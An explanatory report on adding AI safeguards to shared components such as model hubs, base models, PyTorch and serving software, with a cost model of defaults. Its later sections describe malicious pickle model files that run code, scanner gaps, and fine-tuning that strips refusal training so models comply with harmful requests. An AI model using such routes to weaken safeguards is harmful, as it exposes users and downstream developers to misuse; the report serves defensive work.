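# Building AI safety into shared infrastructure, base models and default tooling

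## What are the shared components, and how could a safeguard in one reach many developers?

Most developers of AI products build on other people's work. They take a model that another organisation trained, adapt it with free software, run it on rented machines and connect it to users through software that others wrote. A shared component is any software, model or service on which many AI developers build. A downstream developer is someone who builds a product or a new model on such components. A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful behaviour, misuse or compromise of an AI system less likely.

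Developers can add safeguards to each of their own products. Alternatively, the makers of shared components can build safeguards in, so that everyone who uses a component gets them. This approach would depend largely on defaults, the settings that apply when a developer chooses nothing.

### One assistant and its parts

A twelve-person firm that sells coffee machines online, for example, might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and repairs. It would start at a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in its spring review of open-source AI (2026). *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) had already described the site as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when it held about 300,000 repositories. A hub can scan uploads for malicious code, delete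 models made for abuse, or ask users to accept conditions before they download. The firm benefits from the first two without having to do anything.

The developer downloads a base model, which its maker trained on a large body of data and which others adapt to their own purposes. The term here includes released chat versions. The download consists mostly of parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and change its weights. The maker may already have built in safeguards. Data filtering removes selected material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

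Developers may not download a model directly from its maker. Large models need expensive hardware, so other groups publish "quantised" copies, which store the weights at lower precision and run on cheaper machines. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three organisations that repackage models this way accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Usage guidance, a recommended filter or anything else the maker ships with the weights reaches those users only if the repackager passes it on.

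The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, in this case a few thousand old support conversations. An open-source training library loads the model's weights, adjusts them using the examples and saves the result. Hugging Face's own library, transformers, is the most common in the hub data collected for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). A library can block code bundled with a downloaded model from running, and it can record what the developer did. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a safeguard inherited from the base model, sometimes by accident.

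The firm has no suitable hardware, so it rents a cloud machine. The cloud provider can check who the customer is and close the account, but it sees little of what the customer does on a bare machine. If the firm had instead rented access to a model that the provider runs, the provider could have monitored usage and screened requests. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, treats such hosts much like application developers in this respect.

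The firm installs a serving program, such as vLLM, on the machine. The program keeps the model in memory, queues incoming requests and sends back answers over the network. Its default settings determine, among other things, whether a stranger who finds the machine's address can use the model without a password.

The last component is the gateway, software that passes an application's requests on to one or more AI models. It usually stores the access keys and counts usage, and it is a natural place to run a guard model, which checks another model's inputs or outputs. Developers can download one such model, Meta's Llama Guard. Shared safeguards of this sort are already widely downloaded. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a small classifier that detects sexually explicit images.

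### Five kinds of safeguard, three degrees of force

These safeguards remove knowledge, change behaviour, filter traffic, restrict access or block unsafe code. They also differ in how much control the downstream developer has. A component's maker can offer a safeguard as an option, switch it on by default, or prevent the developer from switching it off. The table gives an example of each combination.

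| What the safeguard does | Offered as an option | On by default | Impossible for the developer to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes knowledge | The maker publishes a filtered model beside an unfiltered one | Download tools fetch the filtered model unless told otherwise | The maker releases only the filtered model |
| Changes behaviour | A set of refusal examples to mix into fine-tuning | The released chat version declines harmful requests | A hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune |
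| Filters traffic | A guard model as a separate download | A gateway that starts with its guard model running | A provider that screens every request to the models it hosts |
| Restricts access | A serving program that supports passwords | A serving program that accepts only local connections until the operator changes this | A cloud provider that turns away unverified customers |
| Blocks unsafe code | A scanner that the developer can run | A library that ignores code packed with a model unless the developer sets a flag | A hub that deletes infected files |

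The right-hand column applies to fewer cases than it appears to. Anyone with the weights on their own machine can train them further, and anyone with open-source code can edit it. Developers can therefore change or remove a safeguard unless someone else operates the component or the safeguard is the absence of something, such as knowledge the model lacks. Even then, more training may bring that knowledge back. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made, are an example of a safeguard that depends on who runs the model. Partnership on AI points out that a company running a closed model can add a watermark to text as the model generates it, while the user of an open model can skip that step.

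Preventing a single harm can also require safeguards in several components. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, Partnership on AI assigns screening of training data to the model's maker, and content filtering to both the maker and those who adapt the model. Hosting services can ban models tailored to making such images, and application developers can add detection and a way for users to report abuse. The drawback of spreading the work is that each party may assume another has done it, as our coffee-machine firm very likely would.

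### When the least careful developer sets the level

Publishing good safety methods may not be enough to get developers to adopt them, and the economics of public goods partly explains why. A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that, as with other public goods, markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so each has reason to wait for the others.

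That argument does not settle whose contribution matters most. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the relevant distinction in 1983. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution sets the level that everyone enjoys; with a weakest-link good, the smallest one does. His picture of the second was a low island where each household builds its own stretch of sea wall, and the flood comes in at the lowest stretch. If $x_i$ is the effort of developer $i$, the level of protection is

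$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \quad \text{for a best-shot good}, \qquad \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) \quad \text{for a weakest-link good}.$$

Inventing a safety method is close to a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory works out how to do it, others can use the method too. Protection in use can be a weakest-link problem, where a single unprotected system is enough to cause a disaster, so the invention alone may help very little. Suppose 500 developers each run a system that could cause the same disaster, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaving out the safeguard. The chance that all 500 include it is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If the safeguard is instead on by default in a component that all 500 use, every system has it unless someone switches it off. However, a flaw in that component would expose all 500 at once.

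Most AI harms do not have this form, though. If the coffee-machine firm's assistant invents a refund policy, the firm and its customers bear the loss, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make it worse. The same is true of leaked customer records and biased screening of job applicants. When such harms are of similar size across firms, a check that reaches 90% of firms prevents about 90% of the harm it can catch. Partial coverage is therefore useful, and each additional developer reached adds to the benefit.

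The weakest-link form applies only when one unprotected system is enough to cause damage that everyone else's care cannot offset. The standard example is help with making a dangerous pathogen, because the person seeking help can try several models and needs only one capable model that will answer. Defaults are also weakest in this case. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed choices, from misuse, which includes deliberately removing guardrails. A default changes what careless people do, but someone who wants the safeguard gone will look for a way to turn it off, or for an older model of similar ability that never had it. A shared component helps against that person only if it withholds the knowledge or the access, or if its safeguard is very hard to remove.

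A mild default in a popular library may do a lot of good against harms that add up. Popularity is not enough for weakest-link harms, which need a safeguard that comes from the right-hand column of the table and covers nearly every capable system.

### How few components carry how many developers

How many developers a safeguard reaches depends on how many use the component it is built into. Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's complete weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models. Of these, 2,875 models (about 0.3%) made up 49.6% of all downloads.

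Hugging Face credits the same 49.6% to just the top 200 models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim in rounded form. The 200 appears to be a mistake, because the researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models.

For safeguards inside a base model, the better measure is how many later models descend from it. Laufer and colleagues mapped these family trees across 1.86 million models. One modest-sized family, IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned versions and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and the other 128 models all descend from those two. A safeguard in IBM's weights could in principle reach the whole family, but for most of it, that also depended on the choices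 of two intermediate developers.

Most new models derived from prominent open language models are now built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and the new models that others derived from them. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Someone trying to reach developers through the most popular base model would have needed to work with Meta in the summer of 2024 and with Alibaba eighteen months later.

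The totals vary with the counting method, so the ranking is safer to rely on than any one number. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that found 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the hub, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

Downloads are also a rough guide to use. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM's automated tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for real work. Conversely, a bank that copies a model once to its own servers may count as a single download however many customers it serves. Models rank differently by traffic through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many models. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026 DeepSeek's models handled 31.1% of the open-model text there and Xiaomi's handled 27.2%.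 OpenRouter's users are a limited group, so this does not overturn the download figures, but it suggests that the models developers adapt are partly different from the ones they call through a gateway, and that a safeguard in one place would miss many people in the other. A safeguard in cloud platforms would also miss many people. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, and many of those run on a single good graphics card without a cloud provider.

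### What gets passed on

A safeguard in a base model reaches many developers only if it survives in the models derived from that base. Licences and model documentation offer some indirect evidence of what survives. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in about 15% of them, with changes tending towards more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on, yet when child models changed it, they most often adopted licences with no such provisions. Model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, shrank to about half the parent's length.

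About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". The wording appeared in fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) but not in merged or quantised ones, so the researchers inferred that fine-tuning libraries were producing it. Tens of thousands of developers left this text in without anyone having to persuade them, while terms they had to carry forward themselves often got lost. This is encouraging for safety defaults, but a safeguard may reduce speed or usefulness, whereas boilerplate has no such drawback for developers.

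Developers also inherit decisions they cannot inspect. The Open Source Initiative warns that when a model's maker shares neither data nor code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". This is becoming more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. If the coffee-machine firm picks a model without such data, it cannot directly check whether the maker filtered the data.

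## Why would a default be adopted where a published method is not?

Anyone can read a published safety method for free, but a developer who wants to use it has to find it, understand it, fit it to a particular model and check that it works. If a shared component already includes the method, the component's maker has done most of that work once for everyone. A small cost model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this changes what developers do.

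### Adding a safeguard and keeping one

Let $b$ be the developer's own benefit from a safeguard, such as fewer complaints. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of adding it, $m$ its running cost (delay, wrong refusals, lost performance) and $s$ the cost of switching it off, with everything totalled over the life of the product. A developer who starts without the safeguard adds it if

$$b \ge F + m.$$

If the safeguard is already on, keeping it is worth $b - m$ to the developer and removing it costs $s$. The developer therefore keeps it if

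$$b \ge m - s.$$

Suppose the safeguard is a filter that blocks abusive and threatening messages, with $F = 8$, $m = 3$ and $s = 1$. Developers add it themselves only if $b$ is at least 11, but they keep it as a default if $b$ is at least 2.

| Developer | $b$ | Adds the filter unprompted? | Keeps it as a default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee-machine firm, which doesn't want its assistant to insult customers | 5 | No | Yes |
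| A hobbyist with a private chatbot | 1 | No | No |
| A harasser who wants threatening messages by the hundred | −10 | No | No |

The default changes the outcome only for developers whose $b$ is between 2 and 11. That range is $F + s$ wide, so defaults make the most difference for safeguards that take a lot of work to add.

A default removes $F$ but leaves $m$ in place. If a filter slows every answer or blocks ordinary questions, many developers will turn it off even though it took them no effort to install. Reducing $m$ from 3 to 2 would be enough to keep the hobbyist on the default. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 would also work, but it would annoy people with good reasons to change the setting. Keeping the harasser on the default would require raising $s$ to 13, which is rarely possible for software on the harasser's own machine but may be possible for a content filter that a cloud provider runs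 on its servers.

A developer with $b = 2.5$ keeps the filter at a small loss, because removing it would mean a larger one. That may be good for other people, since $b$ leaves out their benefit. But developers would keep a bad safeguard for the same reason.

### What stops developers who are already worried

Developers describe something much like $F$ when asked what gets in the way of safety work. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on pre-trained models. They interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each, analysed 16 of the interviews, and surveyed another 86 people through the recruitment site Prolific. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

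At least 78% of survey respondents rated each of eight safety concerns as very or extremely important, so lack of concern was not the problem. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for safety in some way, but only five described looking into a model's safety-related information before building on it, and eight relied on the companies supplying the models to follow good practice. The effort put into testing also varied widely. One interviewee asked the model a random selection of questions and looked at the answers, while another had people review the examples that scored badly on automatic measures.

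When asked about obstacles, 83% of respondents agreed that they lacked staff, 84% that documentation was poor and 86% that they lacked technical knowledge. Only 64% agreed that safety came at the expense of performance, the lowest figure for any of the 11 obstacles. Staff time, missing documentation and unfamiliar techniques belong mostly to $F$, while lost performance belongs to $m$, so it looks like defaults could help a lot. However, 83% also agreed that monitoring and maintaining a model after release was difficult, and a default may leave much of that ongoing work to the developer.

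About 27% of respondents gave safety testing for misuse low priority, compared with 16% for testing the model's own behaviour. Yet irresponsible or unintended use featured in 30.9% of the incidents and malicious use in 27.7%. A low $b$ would explain the gap, since misuse often hurts people other than the developer, but respondents could also lack knowledge of how to test for misuse. All of these practices are self-reported, and the incidents did not necessarily involve the participants' products.

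The updated *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that adoption is a bottleneck. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and drew on a much larger group of experts, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In some prominent cases, researchers had predicted the problem and known for years how to mitigate it, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. On child sexual abuse material and "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people), the group considers the science comparatively mature and sees the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that are easy to remove. For watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, it names standardisation and integration into applications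 as the largest barrier.

This is expert judgement, not a count of incidents, and it does not show how many incidents a default would have stopped. Bengio and colleagues propose a different remedy, stronger incentives and accountability, which means raising $b$ in the cost model. That remedy works well alongside a default. A penalty would have to raise $b$ from 1 to 11 to make the hobbyist add the filter unprompted, but raising it to 2 is enough if the filter is already on.

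### How strongly people stick to defaults

People often keep a default without weighing costs and benefits, although the cost model assumes that developers weigh them. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In each dataset, some people had to opt in to something and others had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or 0.63 after the researchers allowed for datasets that came from the same study or article. For yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

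The effects varied widely around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a clear negative effect in two. They worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. To find out why, two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger three mechanisms. Defaults were more effective when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The ease of sticking with the default made no detectable difference.

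That last result is only weak evidence against including $s$ in the cost model, because the coders' ratings were rough and, as Jachimowicz and colleagues note, the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

The finding about recommendations suggests an effect that the cost model leaves out. A developer who finds a filter switched on in a respected library may conclude that its maintainers had a good reason, and so raise their estimate of $b$. The effect could be smaller or disappear if the developer distrusts the maintainers.

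Defaults also had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021). The paper reported four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. Someone setting up a chatbot in an afternoon is therefore more likely to keep the supplied settings than a company that spends a month tuning its product. A purchase or a form is also usually a single decision, whereas a developer faces the running cost of a safeguard every day. The 27-point average is good evidence that defaults can matter, but it doesn't reliably predict how many developers would keep a particular filter.

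### Microsoft's change to sign-in security

Computer security is a closer comparison, because organisations there had to choose whether to use a protective setting that already existed. Multifactor sign-in asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. Microsoft began offering it to organisations using its cloud identity service in 2014, and the company's data suggested that it could stop more than 99.9% of account break-ins. Yet Weinert (2020), who worked on Microsoft's identity security, reported in *Introducing security defaults* that by the most optimistic measure only about 9% of organisational users ever encountered it, "despite marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". Most small businesses and individual developers wanted the quickest route to working email or a first application, and did not touch security settings until after they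 had been hacked.

In October 2019 Microsoft started switching on "security defaults" for new customer organisations. These required everyone to register for multifactor sign-in and blocked older programs that could not support it. By January 2020 the defaults were on in more than 60,000 new organisations, and over 5,000 existing ones had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more detailed access controls instead. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, and most had left them on. Those organisations had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall.

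These are the company's own figures, not results from a controlled experiment. The 9% is a share of users, while opt-outs are counted by organisation, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of the default. The first opt-out figure also came only about three months after the launch. New organisations may differ from old ones in size, activity and attractiveness to attackers, which could account for part of the 80%. Still, most users lacked the protection after years of promotion, and very few organisations removed it once it was on. The default probably explains much of that difference.

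Microsoft also tried to limit how much the defaults disrupted customers' work. When it extended them to existing customers in 2022, it began with organisations that were not actively using the older sign-in programs, because the change would break the least for them. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it altogether. They can still turn the defaults off, according to Microsoft's documentation. In October 2024 Microsoft went further for the most sensitive accounts and made multifactor sign-in mandatory for three of its administration sites.

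Multifactor sign-in is a favourable case for defaults, though. It protects the organisation that uses it, so $b$ is high, and it usually takes each user a few seconds. More developers would probably switch off a filter against harassment, which mainly protects strangers and may delay or wrongly block the developers' own customers throughout the day.

### Does an inherited safeguard make developers careless?

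One objection is that defaults give false assurance. Developers who believe that someone upstream has dealt with safety may stop testing their own systems, and the inherited safeguard may be weaker than they think. The tendency to read a default as a recommendation makes this worse, because developers who trust a safeguard enough to leave it on may also see less need to check it.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) measured part of this effect by showing short programs for loading a shared model to 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models. One pair of programs used Keras, a popular training library, and differed only in whether a setting called "safe mode" was on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about hidden code running on their machine fell from 44 to 8. Yet the researchers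 had found ways to run hidden code despite Keras's protections, and Keras's maintainers then fixed those flaws.

The name of the setting may have mattered. PyTorch, another training library, has a comparable setting with the drier name "weights only", and comfort rose less for it, from 5.9 to 7.0. PyTorch has since made that setting the default. However, it also required people to supply the model's code separately, which may have worried them regardless of the name.

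Thirty-nine of the 53 said that scanning by model hubs, too, would make them more comfortable. But Hugging Face labelled malicious files "Safe" when the researchers uploaded them in a format that none of its scanners supported.

This small survey measured how people felt and does not show that anyone tested less. Some of the extra comfort was also justified, since safe mode does block simpler attacks. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in applications. Users made up for poor documentation partly by running their own tests and comparing information from several places, which suggests that developers do not simply trust whatever they download. But poor documentation is a visible gap, while a "safe" label may hide the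 gap that would have prompted a test. Only about one in 20 of the users invited took part, and they may well be more careful than the rest.

Whether false assurance outweighs the benefit of a default depends on how much testing it displaces and how well the safeguard works. Suppose that 30 of 100 similar firms would test their own systems, and that testing prevents 30% of the harm at each of those firms, or 9% of the total. If an inherited safeguard prevents 40% of the harm everywhere, the default is a large improvement even if all 30 firms stop testing. If the safeguard has silently stopped working at nine firms in ten, it prevents only 4% of the total, less than the lost testing would have prevented. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a safeguard that fails unnoticed is much more worrying than one that is merely imperfect.

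In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained two small open-weight models on ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out safety-related questions. The training made the models less safe and the results of safety tests less consistent. A developer may also download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. Only 31.4% of the users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, so many would not know about earlier changes.

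Even a safeguard that works perfectly covers only some harms. Refusal training may stop the coffee-machine firm's assistant from explaining how to make a weapon, but it won't stop the assistant from inventing a refund policy. If the firm skips its own tests because the model has a reputation for safety, it loses protection against the failure it is most likely to see.

This objection is a reason to be careful about what a default promises, and to make some of the testing a default too. A hub could label a file "not scanned" when no scanner supports its format. A training library could ask a model the same safety questions before and after fine-tuning, several times each because the results vary, and show the developer both sets of scores. The coffee-machine firm would then find out that its filter or refusal training had weakened, even if it hadn't thought to check.

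## What can training libraries do by default?

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training open models, now protects users by default against harmful code hidden in model files. Developers previously had to turn this protection on themselves. Libraries could try similar defaults for a model's behaviour, because fine-tuning runs through them and often weakens refusals that the model's maker trained in. So far they have done much less about this.

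### Files that run code when someone opens them

A library saves a model by turning objects in memory into a file, and loads it by rebuilding the objects. PyTorch long relied on pickle for this, a module that comes with Python. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is basically a stack of instructions. Most of them rebuild ordinary data such as numbers and lists, but some import a function by name and run it. This lets pickle save almost any object, but it also lets whoever made the file run a program on the computer of anyone who opens it.

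*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Some malicious models on Hugging Face carried code to steal login details or to give an outsider remote control of the machine. Someone at the coffee-machine firm could run such code just by downloading a stranger's support model and opening it to see whether it works.

In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a safer way to load such files. If a developer passes `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`, the function that opens them, PyTorch follows the pickle instructions with a restricted reader. This reader calls only functions on a short approved list, roughly those needed to rebuild the weights. The default remained `False` for about two years, so the option protected only developers who knew to set it.

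From version 2.4, PyTorch warned developers that the default would change, and version 2.6 changed it to `True`. PyTorch called this an "important security improvement measure" and acknowledged that it would break existing code. The developer mikaylagawarecki cited a recent attack as a reason for the switch in the forum notice *BC-Breaking Change*. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance had sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting code in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

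The effect on a developer depends on what is in the file. Plain weights load as before. If the file contains other kinds of object, loading stops with an error message that explains how to approve them one by one. If it contains a whole model object, loading fails and the developer has to set `weights_only=False`. PyTorch had long advised against saving models this way. It also pointed people to TorchFix, which finds every place in a project where the code doesn't specify the setting.

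### Who kept the safe mode and who switched it off

Kellas and colleagues estimated how much the new default would break. They took popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and checked the functions each file called against PyTorch's approved list. Of 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the safe mode would not load. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the latest month. Many of the blocked functions came from legitimate libraries, such as the numerical library NumPy.

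Some projects requested the safe mode explicitly instead of relying on the new default. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models, changed two of its scripts to do this because users with an older PyTorch would otherwise still get the unsafe mode. The change, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, cites the risk that an attacker might swap a file on the user's disk or persuade someone to resume training from a malicious checkpoint.

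Other projects turned the safe mode off again. The checkpoint library torchsnapshot stopped working with PyTorch 2.6, and maintainers of Nixpkgs, a large collection of ready-to-install software, repaired their copy in *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* by adding `weights_only=False` to a single call. According to a comment beside the patch, torchsnapshot itself still has to adapt. Flair, a library for analysing text, also switched the safe mode off because its own models, one of which has been downloaded over a million times, need functions that are not on PyTorch's list.

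In the cost model from the previous section, $s$ is tiny here, just one argument. The running cost $m$ is close to zero for most developers, whose files load exactly as before, but flair's maintainers had a library that couldn't open its own models. Unsurprisingly, they turned the safe mode off. This also turned it off for their users, which the cost model doesn't account for. Someone who calls flair's loading function never sees the argument and may well assume that PyTorch's new default still applies.

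Reducing $m$ for projects like flair would probably do more good than making the setting harder to change. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models legitimately use, then generates a list of approved functions. On a test set of 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, blocked every malicious one and added about 2.6% to loading time. PyTorch's safe mode loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models. But PickleBall still failed to load about a fifth of them, and developers who need one of those models will set `weights_only=False` just as before.

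Scanning files before loading them has a similar problem with false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. If a quarter of harmless models set off a warning, people will probably learn to ignore the warnings. The researchers' own scanner had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on a larger set and missed none of the 92 malicious models, but they built both the scanner and the test set, so other researchers need to repeat the result.

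### Flaws in the safe mode itself

The restricted reader is complicated software, and it has had serious bugs. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) describes a critical flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. It affected every version up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. Developers who had switched the safe mode on early, as PyTorch's documentation advised, were therefore exposed to a danger they had reason to think they had avoided.

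The second flaw became public in January 2026, when the safe mode had already been the default for several versions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code in versions before 2.10.0, which fixed the problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of the end of January.

The new default is still better than the old one despite both flaws, because the old one let any malicious file run code without exploiting a flaw. But a fix spreads more slowly than the news of it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists two Debian releases as vulnerable, and one of them ships PyTorch 1.13.1, which is also too old to have the new default. A change in a shared library reaches only people who update, and many people get their copy from a distributor that rarely updates.

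### A format with nothing to run

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem by leaving instructions out of the file. A safetensors file starts with a short header in JSON, a plain text format, that lists each array of weights with its shape and position. The weights follow as raw numbers. The loading program has nothing to execute, so it needs no approved list. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security audit cleared the format to become the default. It also reports that loading is around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, which gives developers a reason to switch besides security.

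Developers rarely converted old models to the safetensors format when asked. Hugging Face runs a tool that automatically converts a model and sends its owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that use of safetensors was rising and that many adoptions came from this tool, but that most developers ignored its requests. Hugging Face's transformers library took a more effective approach for new models. Since late 2023, it has saved them as safetensors unless the developer chooses otherwise.

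Researchers have mostly counted the pickle files that safetensors is meant to replace. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites earlier work for the 2023 estimate in the table.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Share using pickle |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Models in the open-model ecosystem | 80% |
| March 2025 | All Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads (Kellas and colleagues) | 44.9% |
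| July 2025 to June 2026 | Newly created Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads (Qin and colleagues) | 9.3% |

There has clearly been a fall, but its size is uncertain because the last row leaves out every older repository, where pickle files are most likely to remain. Downloads of repositories containing pickle files even rose for a while, from 500 million a month to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those were of repositories that also held a safetensors copy, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Large organisations also keep releasing new ones, and the most popular in Qin and colleagues' count is from OpenAI and has 7.2 million monthly downloads.

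PyTorch was slow to support the safetensors format. In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch's development. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the risk of running malicious code had seemed acceptable while the field was young. In Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, the maintainers say they want a safe format to be the default everywhere. In July, PyTorch (2026) announced that `torch.load` could open safetensors files without a separate library in version 2.13. The feature is labeled "API Unstable", meaning that its details may still change. The announcement covers only loading, so a developer who saves a model with PyTorch's own tools can't yet count on getting the safer format.

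PyTorch is still extending the safe mode to other parts of the library. Version 2.14, in September 2026, added `weights_only=True` as an option for receiving the Python objects that machines send each other when they train a model together (PyTorch, 2026). Developers have to know about the option to use it, as they did with `torch.load` in 2022. None of this helps if an attacker compromises the library package itself.

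### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on a harmless file can still make it less safe. The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned the chat models Llama 2 (Meta, 7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. After training on Alpaca, one of those collections, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

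A likely explanation is that such collections contain almost nothing but helpful answers, with few or no refusals to balance them. The model still has the harmful knowledge, and training on thousands of examples in which the right response is to answer pushes it back towards using that knowledge. The coffee-machine firm's support conversations would look much the same.

Both of those models are old, but the 2025 work on two small open-weight models, described in the previous section, found the same problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found a related loss in four newer models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, after preference training. This stage comes after a model has learned to follow instructions. Each example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and the model learns to produce responses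 more like the preferred ones. General ability improved, but the models complied with more harmful requests than before. They also refused fewer innocent requests, so part of the effect was a general drop in their tendency to refuse. Most users would welcome fewer refusals of innocent requests, which makes the increase in harmful compliance easy to miss.

The loss can be specific. During preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model family from the non-profit laboratory Ai2, learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the model had refused such prompts just before that stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced the behaviour, which nobody had planted, to particular training examples and confirmed the link by changing the data and retraining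 the model.

### Mixing in safety examples

A library could counteract the drift by adding refusals to whatever data the developer supplies. It would keep a small set of harmful requests with suitable refusals and spread them through the training run in a fixed proportion. At 3%, a run on 3,000 support conversations would need about 90 extra examples and take barely longer to train.

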